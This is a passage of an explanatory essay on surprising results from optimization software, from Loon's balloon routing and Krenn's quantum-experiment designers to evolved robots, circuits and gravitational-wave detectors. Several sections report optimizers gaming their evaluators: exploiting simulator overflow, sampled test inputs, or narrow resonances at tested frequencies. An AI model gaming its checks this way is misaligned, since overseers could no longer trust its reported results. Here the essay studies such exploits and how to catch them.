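Hodjat's run probably used the 11-bit multiplexer. Liang and colleagues used that size on EC-Star, following work that Hodjat and Hormoz Shahrzad had published in 2015. If Hodjat's run did too, the decisive test had only 2,048 cases and took almost no computing time. Liang and colleagues note that researchers like multiplexers because they are "difficult to learn but easy to check". There are roughly 10^616 different functions of 11 bits, but checking one takes only 2,048 steps.

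Many searches score candidates on only some of the inputs, so a program with a perfect score can still have errors that a complete test would reveal. *Boolean 11-Multiplexer Problem*, a web page about a related evolutionary method, describes runs that used a random sample of 160 of the 2,048 inputs. A program that was wrong on eight inputs would have about a 52 per cent chance of a perfect score on such a sample. The distributed form of EC-Star also scored candidates on part of the data at a time.

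For larger problems, reasoning has to replace some of the testing. *A Layered Learning Approach to Scaling in Learning Classifier Systems* (2020) reports validating a learned rule on multiplexers of 1,034 and 8,205 bits. The smaller one has more than 10^311 possible inputs, so any test can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The rule itself is better evidence, because a reader can check that it is correct for any size. It converts the address to an ordinary number and uses that number, together with the length of the address, to locate the data bit.

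Sometimes a theorem makes a complete test possible even when there seem to be infinitely many cases. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are out of order. Liang and colleagues cite a proof that a network sorts every possible input if it correctly sorts every combination of zeros and ones. That means 256 tests are enough for a network with eight inputs.

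Even a complete test can miss wrong answers if the code that checks them has a bug. Lehman and colleagues don't say whether Hodjat's team wrote new code for the test or reused the code that had computed the scores, in which case the same bug could have affected both. Examining the program removed most of that doubt, because it explained how so few rules could be enough.

In 1997, Robert Feldt also suspected an error in his results, but found that the evolved programs were exploiting a flaw in his simulator. He was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect results almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator. Some candidates braked so violently that the force was too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled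 over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

The multiplexer's definition gives the correct answer for every input, but Feldt had nothing like it. His simulator was his only source of answers, so he needed to inspect its force calculation or compare it with real physics.

### The robot that walked on its elbows

Antoine Cully and three colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage, such as a broken leg, in under two minutes. They evolved a large collection of gaits in a simulator. A damaged robot could then try gaits from that collection in the real world until it found one that still worked. They described the system in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), which *Nature* published the following year.

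To get a wide variety of gaits, Cully's team used an algorithm called MAP-Elites. As *Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search* (2017) explains, researchers choose a few numbers that capture the main differences between behaviours. These numbers define a grid, and the algorithm tries to fill each cell with a good solution. The team used six numbers, each the share of time one leg touched the ground in simulation. A gait in which every leg is on the ground half the time belongs in the cell (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

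The search takes a controller from the grid, changes it at random and runs it in the simulator. The six measurements determine which cell it belongs in. If that cell is empty, the new controller goes in; otherwise, the faster of the two stays. An ordinary search for speed would soon discard a slow, peculiar gait, but in MAP-Elites it competes only with other gaits in the same cell. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of measurements. The 2017 paper used six measurements of body orientation with five levels each, giving 5^6 = 15,625 cells.

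One corner of Cully's grid was the cell (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), for a robot that walks without its feet touching the ground. The team thought this cell would be impossible to fill, but MAP-Elites found a controller for it. The video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. Its feet may have touched the ground at the start, but the simulator ignored the first few tenths of a second so that the starting position would not affect the measurement.

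Nobody reports how long the team was puzzled, but watching a video seems to have been enough to settle their doubt. If they had excluded the cell in advance as impossible, they would not have discovered the gait.

The video showed the feet in the air, so a faulty contact reading was an unlikely explanation, but it could not show that the simulated physics was right. Lehman and colleagues describe another simulator, for soft robots, that saved time by using coarser time steps for small bodies. Robots evolved with so few parts that their lowest ones sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed those parts back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. A viewer could see that the movement was odd, but had to know how the simulator handled collisions to explain it.

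Lehman and colleagues describe elbow walking only in simulation, so the physical robot may not be able to do it. That would do little harm for Cully's purpose, because the damaged robot tests gaits on a real floor and would abandon one that failed. Peter Bentley's evolved furniture passed a harder test. Professional designers had told him that a computer could not invent even a table, but one of his evolved tables was still in use almost two decades after it was built.

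Whether elbow walking was an exploit, as Dharna and colleagues call it, depends partly on what the simulator measured. The 2014 paper defines its measurement as the time each *leg* touches the ground, while Lehman and colleagues refer to each *foot*. An elbow is part of a leg, so the zeros were wrong if the simulator measured leg contact but correct if it measured foot contact. The purpose of the grid favours calling the gait a discovery, at least in simulation. The team wanted many different ways to move in case parts of the robot failed, and a gait that doesn't use the feet could help if the feet were damaged.

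Another team used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. In one experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that the arm could not open or close it, and they expected only clumsy pushes. The search found movements that struck the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers open and they closed firmly around it. This defeated the purpose of the experiment, but it would be useful for a robot with a broken gripper.

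Researchers can be right to suspect a bug even when the solution is valid. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They watched the arm and found that its main motor was completely disabled. The controllers still reached the target by turning the elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot.

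### Thompson's circuit and what it was for

Lehman and colleagues compare Hodjat's program with a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved. Thompson did not contribute to the collection, so they summarize his 1996 paper. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a high-frequency electrical signal from a lower-frequency one. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections a user can rearrange with software. After 5,000 generations, the evolved circuit did this perfectly.

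Thompson had hoped for that result, but he was surprised when he investigated how the circuit worked. He switched off some elements of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, and the circuit performed worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a subtle electromagnetic influence between neighbouring parts. The circuit also depended on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip and worked only at the temperatures found in the laboratory.

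Whether this was a discovery depends on the circuit's purpose. Thompson had made a working signal detector for someone who needed only one, in a room with a steady temperature. A manufacturer who wanted to put the design on thousands of chips would have to reject it. Its perfect score would mislead them, because the evaluator had rewarded behaviour that other chips could not reproduce. A researcher who wanted to know what evolution could do without human design habits would call it a discovery, because it used physical effects that an engineer would probably not have considered.

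Hodjat's program also relied on something outside its visible rules, the order of evaluation, but that order was part of EC-Star's software and so was the same on every computer that ran it. Temperature varies from place to place, and chips differ slightly in how they are manufactured. No one can test a circuit at every temperature or on every chip a factory might make, but an engineer can load the design onto several chips and run them across the range of temperatures expected in use. Including those conditions in the evaluator from the start would also make the search favour circuits that cope with them.

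Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved control programs on physical robots whose hardware varied slightly. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors and had to drive towards a lamp. A well-known design does this with small steering corrections. Many of the robots instead spun in loops that gradually brought them closer, which looked inefficient. But the spinning robots coped better with the hardware differences, kept working at higher motor speeds and were less likely to get stuck in corners.

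## Loon's balloons, which engineers steered back by hand

Like the robots that looped towards a lamp, Loon's balloons sometimes reached their targets by routes that looked inefficient. But Loon's engineers could change a balloon's course mid-flight, and they did so the first time they saw one of these routes.

Loon, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, used balloons as floating mobile-phone towers for places with poor coverage, until it closed in 2021. Salvatore Candido's *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight* (2019), a company blog post, describes two cases, one of zigzagging and one of waiting. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had created its navigation system.

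### Steering by changing height

The balloons drifted at 50,000 to 70,000 feet (about 15 to 21 km) and steered mainly by rising or sinking into winds that blew in different directions. A solar-powered pump added air to make a balloon heavier or removed air to make it lighter, until it reached a height where the wind blew in a useful direction. A balloon took about two to four hours to cross its full range of heights, according to *Loon Library*, the team's technical record of the project (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021).

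On long journeys, the balloons "optimize for safety first, and travel time second", Candido (2020) wrote in *Take Me to Kenya*. The software estimated travel times with a map that divided the globe into small cells. It used the weather forecast to simulate a balloon drifting from each cell for six hours at each of several heights, then worked backwards from the target. In an invented example, the wind at one height leads to a cell 60 hours from the target, and the wind at another leads to a cell 40 hours away. The software picks the second height and gives the starting cell a time of 46 hours. After many such steps most cells had a time, and the software chose winds that would take each balloon towards cells with lower times. To keep balloons out of forbidden airspace, it gave the cells there a starting value of 100 days.

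This calculation does not reward a short distance. Alexander and colleagues note that if Kenya is 1,000 km due east of a balloon, the map may still point south-west, towards a faster or more reliable wind. They describe the software as it was near the end of the project, so Candido's two cases may involve earlier versions.

### The zigzag to Peru

In Loon's early days, people often steered the balloons remotely, keeping as close to a straight line as they could. The software sometimes sent a balloon off course, occasionally almost back the way it had come, before it resumed the desired direction. Candido calls this tacking, after the zigzag that lets a sailing boat make progress against the wind. The comparison is loose, because a balloon drifts with the air around it and has no keel to let it move at an angle to the wind.

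When the staff first saw a balloon begin this manoeuvre, they were so surprised that they overrode the software by hand. Even Candido had to "stare for a while" at what the algorithm was doing. The rest of the zigzag had not happened yet, so he could see only that the balloon had turned the opposite way from how a person would have steered it. He was convinced when the first balloon they let finish the manoeuvre set a flight-time record from Puerto Rico to Peru. He does not explain who let that balloon continue, or why.

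The record is good evidence that the zigzag was not a blunder, but it does not show how much time the zigzag saved. Candido mentions no second balloon that took a straighter route at the same time, and the winds that week may have favoured any route. He gives neither the flight time nor the previous record. But Loon kept the behaviour, and in 2019 Candido showed a recent example of a balloon tacking across South America.

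### A detour in two layers of wind

An example with invented figures shows how a detour can save time. A balloon is in the lower of two layers of wind, and its target is 900 km due east. The lower wind blows east at 10 km/h, so the balloon could drift there in 90 hours. But 200 km to the south, a stream in the same layer blows east at 50 km/h.

To reach the stream, the balloon climbs to the upper layer, where the wind carries it south at 20 km/h and west at 10 km/h. After riding the stream, it climbs again and catches an upper wind that blows north at 20 km/h. Each change of height takes four hours, and to keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the balloon doesn't drift during that time.

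| Stage of the detour | Hours since the start | Distance left on the detour | Distance left on the straight route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 900 km | 900 km |
| Climb to the upper layer | 4 | 900 km | 860 km |
| Drift south-west | 14 | 1,020 km | 760 km |
| Sink into the fast stream | 18 | 1,020 km | 720 km |
| Drift 1,000 km east | 38 | 200 km | 520 km |
| Climb to the upper layer | 42 | 200 km | 480 km |
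| Drift 200 km north | 52 | 0 km | 380 km |

On the detour, the balloon travels about 1,420 km instead of 900 but arrives 38 hours sooner. For roughly the first 26 hours, half the trip, it is farther from its target than it would have been on the straight route.

Suppose an engineer loses patience after nine hours, when the balloon is 50 km west and 100 km south of its starting point, and orders it back down. It has not reached the fast stream, so the slow wind carries it east at 10 km/h. It reaches the target's longitude 108 hours after the start, still 100 km too far south. The flight log would show that the balloon strayed, the engineer corrected it, and it was at least 18 hours later than a balloon on the straight route. Most readers of the log would blame the software, although the override turned a 52-hour trip into one of more than 108 hours.

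### The evidence that an override destroys

Nobody watching AlphaGo could take back move 37, so the doubters got more evidence as the game went on. When Loon's staff overrode a balloon, they prevented the result that could have shown they were wrong. They had only the software's prediction for a route no balloon had flown, and people who distrusted the route had little reason to believe the prediction.

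The engineers could not repeat the flight either. Alexander and colleagues, in their work on the balloons' radio links, explain that when a balloon with a faulty link passed out of range, the engineers couldn't send it round again. The wind might bring it back in three to five days, possibly on the other side of the ground station.

Engineers could simulate the abandoned route afterwards only if they knew the winds along it. Nearly all the direct wind measurements that mattered to Loon came from its own balloons, so when staff diverted a balloon, they also lost the measurements it would have made on the way. Alexander and colleagues learned from debugging the network that they had to store both the predicted and the actual state of the system. Engineers could compare a stored prediction of the arrival time with later flights, but the prediction would not replace the missing flight.

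Overriding a good route leaves no evidence of the mistake, just as deleting a good robot design does. If Loon's staff had overridden every zigzag, they could have kept believing indefinitely that straight routes were better. They found out otherwise because they let one balloon finish its route. A team can create the same opportunity on purpose by auditing a sample of the results it would normally reject.

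Candido's account implies that the staff overrode at least one flight before the record, but he doesn't say how many or when. He writes that they "quickly realized" their mistake, which suggests that the doubt was brief. The effect of the overrides is also unknown, though some balloons may have arrived later than necessary and left people on the ground waiting longer for a connection.

### Four balloons over empty ocean

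In late 2017, Loon was providing emergency connections in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. After their time above the island, balloons normally drifted south-west, crossed South America and eventually looped back. Early one morning, Candido noticed on the tracking display that four of them had stopped over a patch of ocean south of the island, where they could serve nobody. He suspected a configuration error in the balloons' instructions.

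He looked for the error and could not find it, so he "began to search for what might be right". He saw from the forecasts that the winds were due to change in the coming days and would carry the balloons straight back to Puerto Rico. The software had estimated that waiting for this change would be quicker than going around by South America. The winds did change, and Candido reports that the balloons returned in less time.

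The forecasts explained the behaviour but were not an independent check, because the software had used forecasts too. That check came when the real winds changed. He does not mention any balloon that took the long route at the same time, so the saving was probably estimated from how long the loop usually took.

Candido's doubt seems to have lasted only until he had studied the forecasts, and the only loss he mentions is his own effort. Loon later added algorithms to make more use of deliberate waiting.

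### Overriding first and investigating first

The software was right in both cases, and the suspicion was reasonable both times. In 2017, however, Candido left the balloons alone while he looked for the suspected error. If he had ordered them onto the usual route, they would probably have come back by way of South America, and nobody would have had reason to think that waiting was better.

Investigating first had little downside because the four balloons were not serving anyone. The same might have been nearly as true in the tacking case, since a balloon needs hours to change height and days to cross a continent, which leaves time to study its plan. But if a balloon is about to enter forbidden airspace or drift over a violent storm, moving it immediately is worth losing some evidence.

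We can't tell whether the tacking case taught the staff to investigate first, because Candido gives no date for it and Loon had investigated a similar surprise as early as 2016. Teller (2017), in *How Project Loons Smart Software Learned to Sail the Winds*, recalls that early that year a few balloons behaved in a "slightly weird way", lingering in an area. The team wondered whether it could make balloons do this deliberately. By the middle of the year it was sending them from Puerto Rico to Peru, where some stayed for as long as three months. The balloons were staying put in both cases the staff investigated, whereas the one they overrode was heading the wrong way, which may have made it seem more urgent to act.

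Loon's engineers also had good reason to distrust some routes. Alexander and colleagues describe steering programs that planned as if the forecast were certain and chose paths that small changes in the wind could spoil. In the two-layer example, a balloon would be stuck 200 km south of its target if the final north-going wind didn't appear. On journeys longer than the ten-day forecast, the planner filled the gap with travel times from past weather, and a simple historical average could send balloons "off in a very wrong direction" when the winds were unusual. Such routes are mild exploits of the estimated travel time.

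On a tracking map, such a route could look just like the start of a successful zigzag. Simulation can help tell the two apart without disturbing the balloon. Loon's Oracle system added random variations to the forecast winds, simulated the flight many times and showed the range of places where the balloon might end up. An engineer has a reason to leave a detour alone if it works in most of the simulations, while an override is easier to justify if the detour works only when every wind matches the forecast.

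### A comparison with a second balloon

Loon later introduced a neural-network controller trained by deep reinforcement learning to keep a balloon near a fixed point. This controller was separate from the planning software in the tacking and loitering cases. Loon and Google published the work in *Nature* in December 2020.

*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes two flight tests. In July 2019, the new controller steered one balloon over Peru while StationSeeker, an older program written by engineers, steered another nearby. Both programs were meant to keep their balloons close to a device on the ground, and nobody intervened. The new controller kept its balloon closer throughout the test.

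The result from a single pair of flights could be luck, as Candido acknowledges, so the team ran a longer test over the Pacific. The new controller steered a group of balloons for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, in a place where the older system was known to perform very well. It kept them within 50 km of the target more often than the older system did, and used less power.

These tests do not show how much time tacking saved. A similar test could have given direct evidence if Loon had sent one balloon by the straightest available route, let a neighbour zigzag, and compared their arrival times. With several such pairs, the engineers could have separated the effect of the route from luck with the winds.

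The Pacific test also made another surprising manoeuvre look less impressive. In 2019, Candido had praised the software for flying figures of eight to stay near a place, where he would have programmed a circle. On the pattern's first trial, a balloon stayed nearby overnight, while those in earlier tests had drifted away within a few hours. By 2020, his explanation was that the older program, StationSeeker, needed the figure of eight because it often rushed at the target, flew past it and had to turn back. The new controller approached more slowly and less often, and let the balloon drift anywhere inside the 50 km circle.

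## Physics experiments designed by software and first thought wrong

A physicist whose software proposes an odd experiment has only a diagram and a calculated result, and building the experiment may take years, whereas Loon's staff could see how a doubtful route turned out within a few days. Mario Krenn, a quantum physicist then at the University of Vienna, was sure in 2016 that one such design was wrong, and he reacted the same way to another some years later, but both were sound. Software that he and two colleagues used to design gravitational-wave detectors also produced layouts that looked absurd, and those have so far worked only in simulation.

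### How MELVIN searched

Krenn's two surprises concerned entanglement. Two photons (particles of light) are entangled when a single quantum state describes the pair and neither photon has a complete state of its own. For example, a pair can be in a superposition, or quantum combination, of "both horizontally polarized" and "both vertically polarized". Measuring either photon's polarization in those directions then gives a random result, but the two photons' results always agree, however far apart they are.

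Polarization has two values, so this entanglement is two-dimensional. A photon's orbital angular momentum, a corkscrew twist in its wave, can take many values, which allows entanglement in three or more dimensions. When three photons share a state, the dimension can differ from one photon to the next. In the following state, each group of digits gives the values for photons one, two and three:

000 + 101 + 210 + 311

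The first photon has four possible values, and the second and third have two each. Each value of the first photon goes with a different combination of the other two. Physicists write this state as (4,2,2).

In late 2013, Krenn and his colleagues tried and failed to design an experiment that would produce a simpler-looking state, 000 + 111 + 222. According to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, they spent weeks on blackboard designs and calculations. Krenn realized that he was only guessing and that a computer could guess faster, so he wrote a program called MELVIN.

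*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes how the program MELVIN worked. MELVIN placed beam splitters, mirrors, holograms and other standard components at random in the paths of the photons. It then calculated the resulting quantum state with symbolic algebra and checked it against the researchers' criteria. If the state failed, MELVIN started again; otherwise, it removed unnecessary parts, reported the design and could add it to its toolbox for later searches.

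In a test on operations that move photons through a cycle of states, MELVIN failed to find a three-step cycle in 250 hours without storing earlier solutions, but took 90 minutes on average when it stored them. In the search for entangled states, there were about 10^15 possible arrangements, and MELVIN found 51 usable experiments in roughly 150 hours on a notebook computer. One of them produced the state for which physicists had failed to find an experiment at the blackboard.

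### More dimensions than two crystals should allow

The design that Krenn took for a mistake started with two crystals. Each crystal occasionally emits a pair of photons when a laser shines on it, and each pair was entangled in three dimensions. Three possibilities from one crystal and three from the other make nine combinations, so Krenn expected entanglement in at most nine dimensions, but MELVIN's output showed more. "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist," he recalls thinking as he read the printouts in a Viennese café in early 2016.

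Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues describe the same design first-hand in an appendix to *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016). They had not expected its state, (10,6,6), from the components available. They don't mention a limit of nine, and a February 2016 version of the MELVIN paper already contained a (10,6,5) design, so the limit may have been less firm than the café story suggests.

The multiplication 3 × 3 assumes that each crystal emits one pair. But crystals emit at random, so when four photons appear together, they may be one pair from each crystal, two pairs from the first, or two pairs from the second.

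Experimenters usually exclude double emissions by counting only events in which four detectors each register a photon. When one crystal emits two pairs, some detector normally receives nothing. In 50 of MELVIN's 51 designs, this was ensured by one photon path that ran from its crystal to a detector without mixing with any other. Krenn therefore had good reason to leave double emissions out of his estimate.

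In the strange design, MELVIN had put the crystals inside an interferometer, a device that splits light paths and recombines them. Two pairs from one crystal could now reach all four detectors. Nothing in the detected photons showed which of the three origins they had, so quantum theory combines the possibilities into one state. The double emissions therefore contributed to the entanglement instead of being left out.

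A rough count shows why nine was no longer a limit. If the values in a pair are 0, 1 and 2, two pairs from a single crystal can have six combinations of values: 00, 01, 02, 11, 12 and 22. Six from each of the two crystals, plus the original nine, make 21. The optics after the crystals discard some combinations and mix others, so this count does not predict the figure of ten, but it is consistent with it. The setup behaved as if it had more than two crystals with overlapping output paths.

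Physicists had known a simpler version of the effect since the early 1990s. In a 1994 experiment by Anton Zeilinger (Krenn's senior colleague in Vienna) and others, photons from one crystal passed through a second, so that the two crystals' output paths coincided. If each crystal alone would produce 1,000 pairs per second, the two together can produce anything from none to 4,000, depending on a small adjustment to the path length. Physicists calculate the rate by adding the amplitudes for a pair coming from each crystal, then squaring the sum. Equal amplitudes give (1 + 1)² = 4 times the rate of one crystal when they are in step, and (1 − 1)² = 0 when they cancel.

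### Turning one odd solution into a method

Krenn's group then reran the search without beam splitters but allowed crystals with overlapping paths, and MELVIN still found high-dimensional states. When they restricted the search further, to two-dimensional polarization, it still found solutions. The last of these was simple enough to show the principle, which the researchers called entanglement by path identity and published in 2017.

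Their basic example has four crystals and four paths, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Crystals 1 and 2 emit horizontally polarized pairs, and crystals 3 and 4 emit vertically polarized ones. None of the pairs is entangled. The laser is weak enough that more than two pairs rarely appear at once.

| Crystals that emit a pair | Paths the photons take | One photon in every path? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | *a*, *c* and *b*, *d* | Yes, all horizontal |
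| 3 and 4 | *c*, *d* and *a*, *b* | Yes, all vertical |
| 1 and 3 | *a*, *c* and *c*, *d* | No, *b* is empty |
| 1 and 4 | *a*, *c* and *a*, *b* | No, *d* is empty |
| 2 and 3 | *b*, *d* and *c*, *d* | No, *a* is empty |
| 2 and 4 | *b*, *d* and *a*, *b* | No, *c* is empty |
| The same crystal twice | two photons in each of two paths | No, two paths are empty |

Only the first two rows can trigger all four detectors. Since the paths overlap, nobody can tell which of these two cases occurred, so the photons end up in a superposition of "all horizontal" and "all vertical". This four-photon state is entangled, although all the pairs used to make it were unentangled.

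Anyone who follows the table can extend it without a computer. Four paths divide into two pairs in three ways (*ab* with *cd*, *ac* with *bd*, and *ad* with *bc*). A third layer of crystals can therefore add a third dimension, but this scheme allows no fourth. Six paths divide into three pairs in five ways without repeating a pair, and six photons can reach five dimensions.

*Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) reports a laboratory demonstration with photons. In 2021 a team led by Lan-Tian Feng at the University of Science and Technology of China, working with Krenn, put four photon-pair sources with overlapping paths on a single photonic chip. Quantum interference should make all four detectors fire together or prevent them from doing so, depending on how the setup is adjusted. The team collected data for more than 16 hours. Aephraim Steinberg, a physicist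 who was not involved, told Scientific American that on an ordinary optical table a tiny movement of one component could have ruined the result.

The chip tested the principle rather than the ten-dimensional state that Krenn had doubted, but it was an independent check because the behavior of real photons does not depend on MELVIN's algebra. Before the chip test, the evidence was that the researchers could explain the state by an effect that other physicists had already measured. Krenn's doubt about the program lasted at most from the café in early 2016 until that October, when the explanation appeared. If he had deleted the result as a bug, the loss might have been large. Steinberg said that, as far as he knew, no human had thought of the generalization in the intervening decades.

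### The entanglement-swapping design

In 2021, Krenn's team began designing experiments with a newer program, PyTheus. One task was entanglement swapping, which Zeilinger and others had proposed in 1993. It starts with two entangled pairs of photons, A with B and C with D. A joint measurement on B and C, called a Bell-state measurement, destroys both and leaves A and D entangled, although A and D have never interacted.

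Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that Krenn's student Sören Arlt asked the software for the best way to do this and got a design that looked nothing like the one from 1993. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn said. The design was simpler than the accepted one. That can be a sign of an exploit, as it was when the repair program "sorted" a list by emptying it.

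Krenn's team confirmed with a separate mathematical analysis that the design would work. Quanta Magazine does not describe the calculation or say how long the doubt lasted. But *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2022) lists new ways of swapping entanglement among its results, which suggests that the team had accepted the idea by October 2022.

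The principle is again a matter of which sources can fill every path. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Entangling independent particles by path identity*, describe a version with four sources of unentangled pairs. Two paths lead to the people who are to share the entanglement, conventionally called Alice and Bob, and two lead to helper detectors. Only two combinations of sources put one photon on each path:

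- If sources 1 and 2 fire, Alice gets a photon from source 1 and Bob one from source 2. Both photons pass through devices that turn their polarization from horizontal to vertical.
- If sources 3 and 4 fire, Alice gets a photon from source 3 and Bob one from source 4. Both stay horizontal.

The helper photons are vertical in either case, so they can't be used to tell which sources fired. Alice's and Bob's photons are therefore in a superposition of "both vertical" and "both horizontal", even though the two photons came from different sources in each case. The experiment needs no entangled pairs at the start and no Bell-state measurement.

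Xiao-Song Ma's group at Nanjing University built the experiment and reported it in December 2024. The photons matched the ideal state with a fidelity of 0.868, where 1 is a perfect match and anything above 0.5 shows entanglement of this kind. The group also ran a Bell test, which combines measurements at several angles into a number *S*. If the photons merely carried results set in advance, *S* could not exceed 2. The group measured 2.27 with an uncertainty of 0.08, more than three standard deviations above the limit.

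In a second version, they ignored one of the helper photons, which ordinary entanglement swapping does not allow. The fidelity fell to 0.614 but was still above 0.5.

These results showed that the design works, but clicks at the helper detectors do not by themselves guarantee that Alice and Bob share an entangled pair. Two further combinations of sources also put a photon on each helper path, but send both remaining photons to Alice or both to Bob. The experimenters exclude those events by counting only the ones in which Alice and Bob each detect a photon.

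Krenn is a co-author of the Nanjing paper, so the group that proposed the design overlapped with the group that tested it. But the apparatus was separate from the software and would have exposed an error shared by PyTheus and the team's own analysis. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025) has since extended the idea to more complex states shared among several places.

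### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only in simulation

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as black hole collisions. The two LIGO detectors in the United States measure them with laser beams sent along two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

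Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology, who had led the optimization of LIGO's design in the mid-2000s, wanted to know whether software could find a better layout. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023), published in *Physical Review X* in 2025, describes the search. Their optimizer, Urania, worked on a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with adjustable properties. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so adjusting these properties can turn one layout into another. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable parameters. Finesse, a simulator common in gravitational-wave research, calculated each candidate's performance. The whole search took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

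Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first outputs were a mess that people could not understand. He said that even after the team had cleaned them up, he would have called such a design "ridiculous" if a student had brought it to him. This doubt was weaker than Krenn's belief that his two designs were impossible, because the simulations already indicated that the detector would perform well. The physicists did not yet have an explanation, and finding one took months.

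The puzzling feature was an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulated between the main interferometer and the final detector. It appears to correspond to a three-kilometre "filter cavity" in the paper's general-purpose design. Laser light pushes on the mirrors, so random changes in its brightness move them slightly and add noise to the measurement. The filter cavity adjusts the light so that this disturbance largely cancels at the readout. Russian theorists had worked out related principles decades earlier, but nobody had pursued them in an experiment. The design also sends a little of the filtered light back into the interferometer, which improves the sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4.

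Adhikari estimates that LIGO's sensitivity would have been "something like 10 or 15%" better all along if these insights had been available during its construction. That figure is not in the 2023 paper, which compares the designs with Voyager, a proposed successor to LIGO, and reports much larger gains. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also tuned Voyager's mirrors, lasers and other parameters for each target.

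| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain over the original Voyager | Largest gain over the tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Very distant black holes | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| After neutron stars merge | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

These are the best values within each range, and the averages can be much lower. For supernovae, the average gain over the tuned Voyager is 1.6. The percentage is an informal estimate for the existing LIGO, while the factors come from simulated comparisons with a machine that has not been built either, so they don't contradict each other. A gain of 10 to 15 per cent would still matter, because a detector that can pick up sources 10 per cent farther away covers 1.1³, or 1.33, times the volume of space, and one that can pick them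 up 15 per cent farther away covers 1.52 times.

### Flaws that the simulator let through

The same search also produced exploits. To save time, Finesse calculates a detector's sensitivity at a limited number of frequencies. When the researchers used fewer than 100, Urania found designs with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies.

Suppose the evaluator checks ten frequencies between 20 and 5,000 Hz. An ordinary detector has a noise level of 1 everywhere. A second detector has a noise level of 0.1 in a 2 Hz band around each tested frequency and 10 everywhere else. (The noise levels and the bandwidth are invented.) The second detector scores ten times better, although it is ten times worse over more than 99 per cent of the range.

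*ADAPT for Science* (2026), which presents a newer system for designing simulated detectors, uses 100 frequencies spaced so that each is the same multiple of the last:

*f*ₖ = 20 × 250^((*k* − 1)/99) Hz, for *k* = 1 to 100

Each frequency is about 5.7 per cent higher than the one before, so near 1,000 Hz the gaps are about 57 Hz wide. With ten frequencies, the next one after 1,000 Hz would be near 1,850 Hz. Smaller gaps make the trick harder but do not rule it out. Recalculating the finished design at frequencies between the tested ones is a simple way to catch it, as long as the optimizer is never given the results.

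A second problem affected designs that the team wanted to keep. The main evaluator counted noise from the laser and from quantum effects but not from the thermal jiggling of the mirror coatings. When the researchers calculated this thermal noise for their simplified designs, they found it was unacceptable in those with short cavities (spaces in which light bounces between mirrors). They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres, which allows a wider beam that averages out more of the jiggling, and optimized again. The general-purpose design still needs better mirror coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

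It is still partly unclear whether the layouts are genuine discoveries. They contain workable ideas that people had neglected, but their full performance depends on how well Finesse represents a real machine. Follow-up work has made the search faster and easier to constrain without answering that question. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate Finesse. On a three-by-three grid, using the network cut the time needed to reach a given sensitivity from more than 32 hours to about three and a half. An optimizer can exploit mistakes in such a network, so they checked the proposed designs with Finesse and retrained the network on the results. This protects against errors in the network but not against errors in Finesse. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026)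 introduces IfoScout, which also works in simulation and adds reinforcement learning and limits that people set in advance.

### Whether to accept only what one understands

The Vienna group did not strictly refuse designs that its staff could not explain, as a cautious laboratory might. *Computer Chooses Quantum Experiments*, a 2016 news report in *Physics*, notes that MELVIN's arrangements should work according to quantum theory, but that Krenn still found it "quite difficult to understand intuitively" what was happening in them. The group had already produced one of the states in the laboratory. Terry Rudolph, a physicist at Imperial College London, expected people to understand few of MELVIN's designs beyond the simplest.

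Researchers can check that a design works without understanding why it works. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, take their idea of understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory that lets them recognize its typical consequences without exact calculation. The table of four crystals passes this test, since a reader can use it to see why a third layer would help and a fourth would not. MELVIN's original (10,6,6) design did not pass, even though its calculated state was correct.

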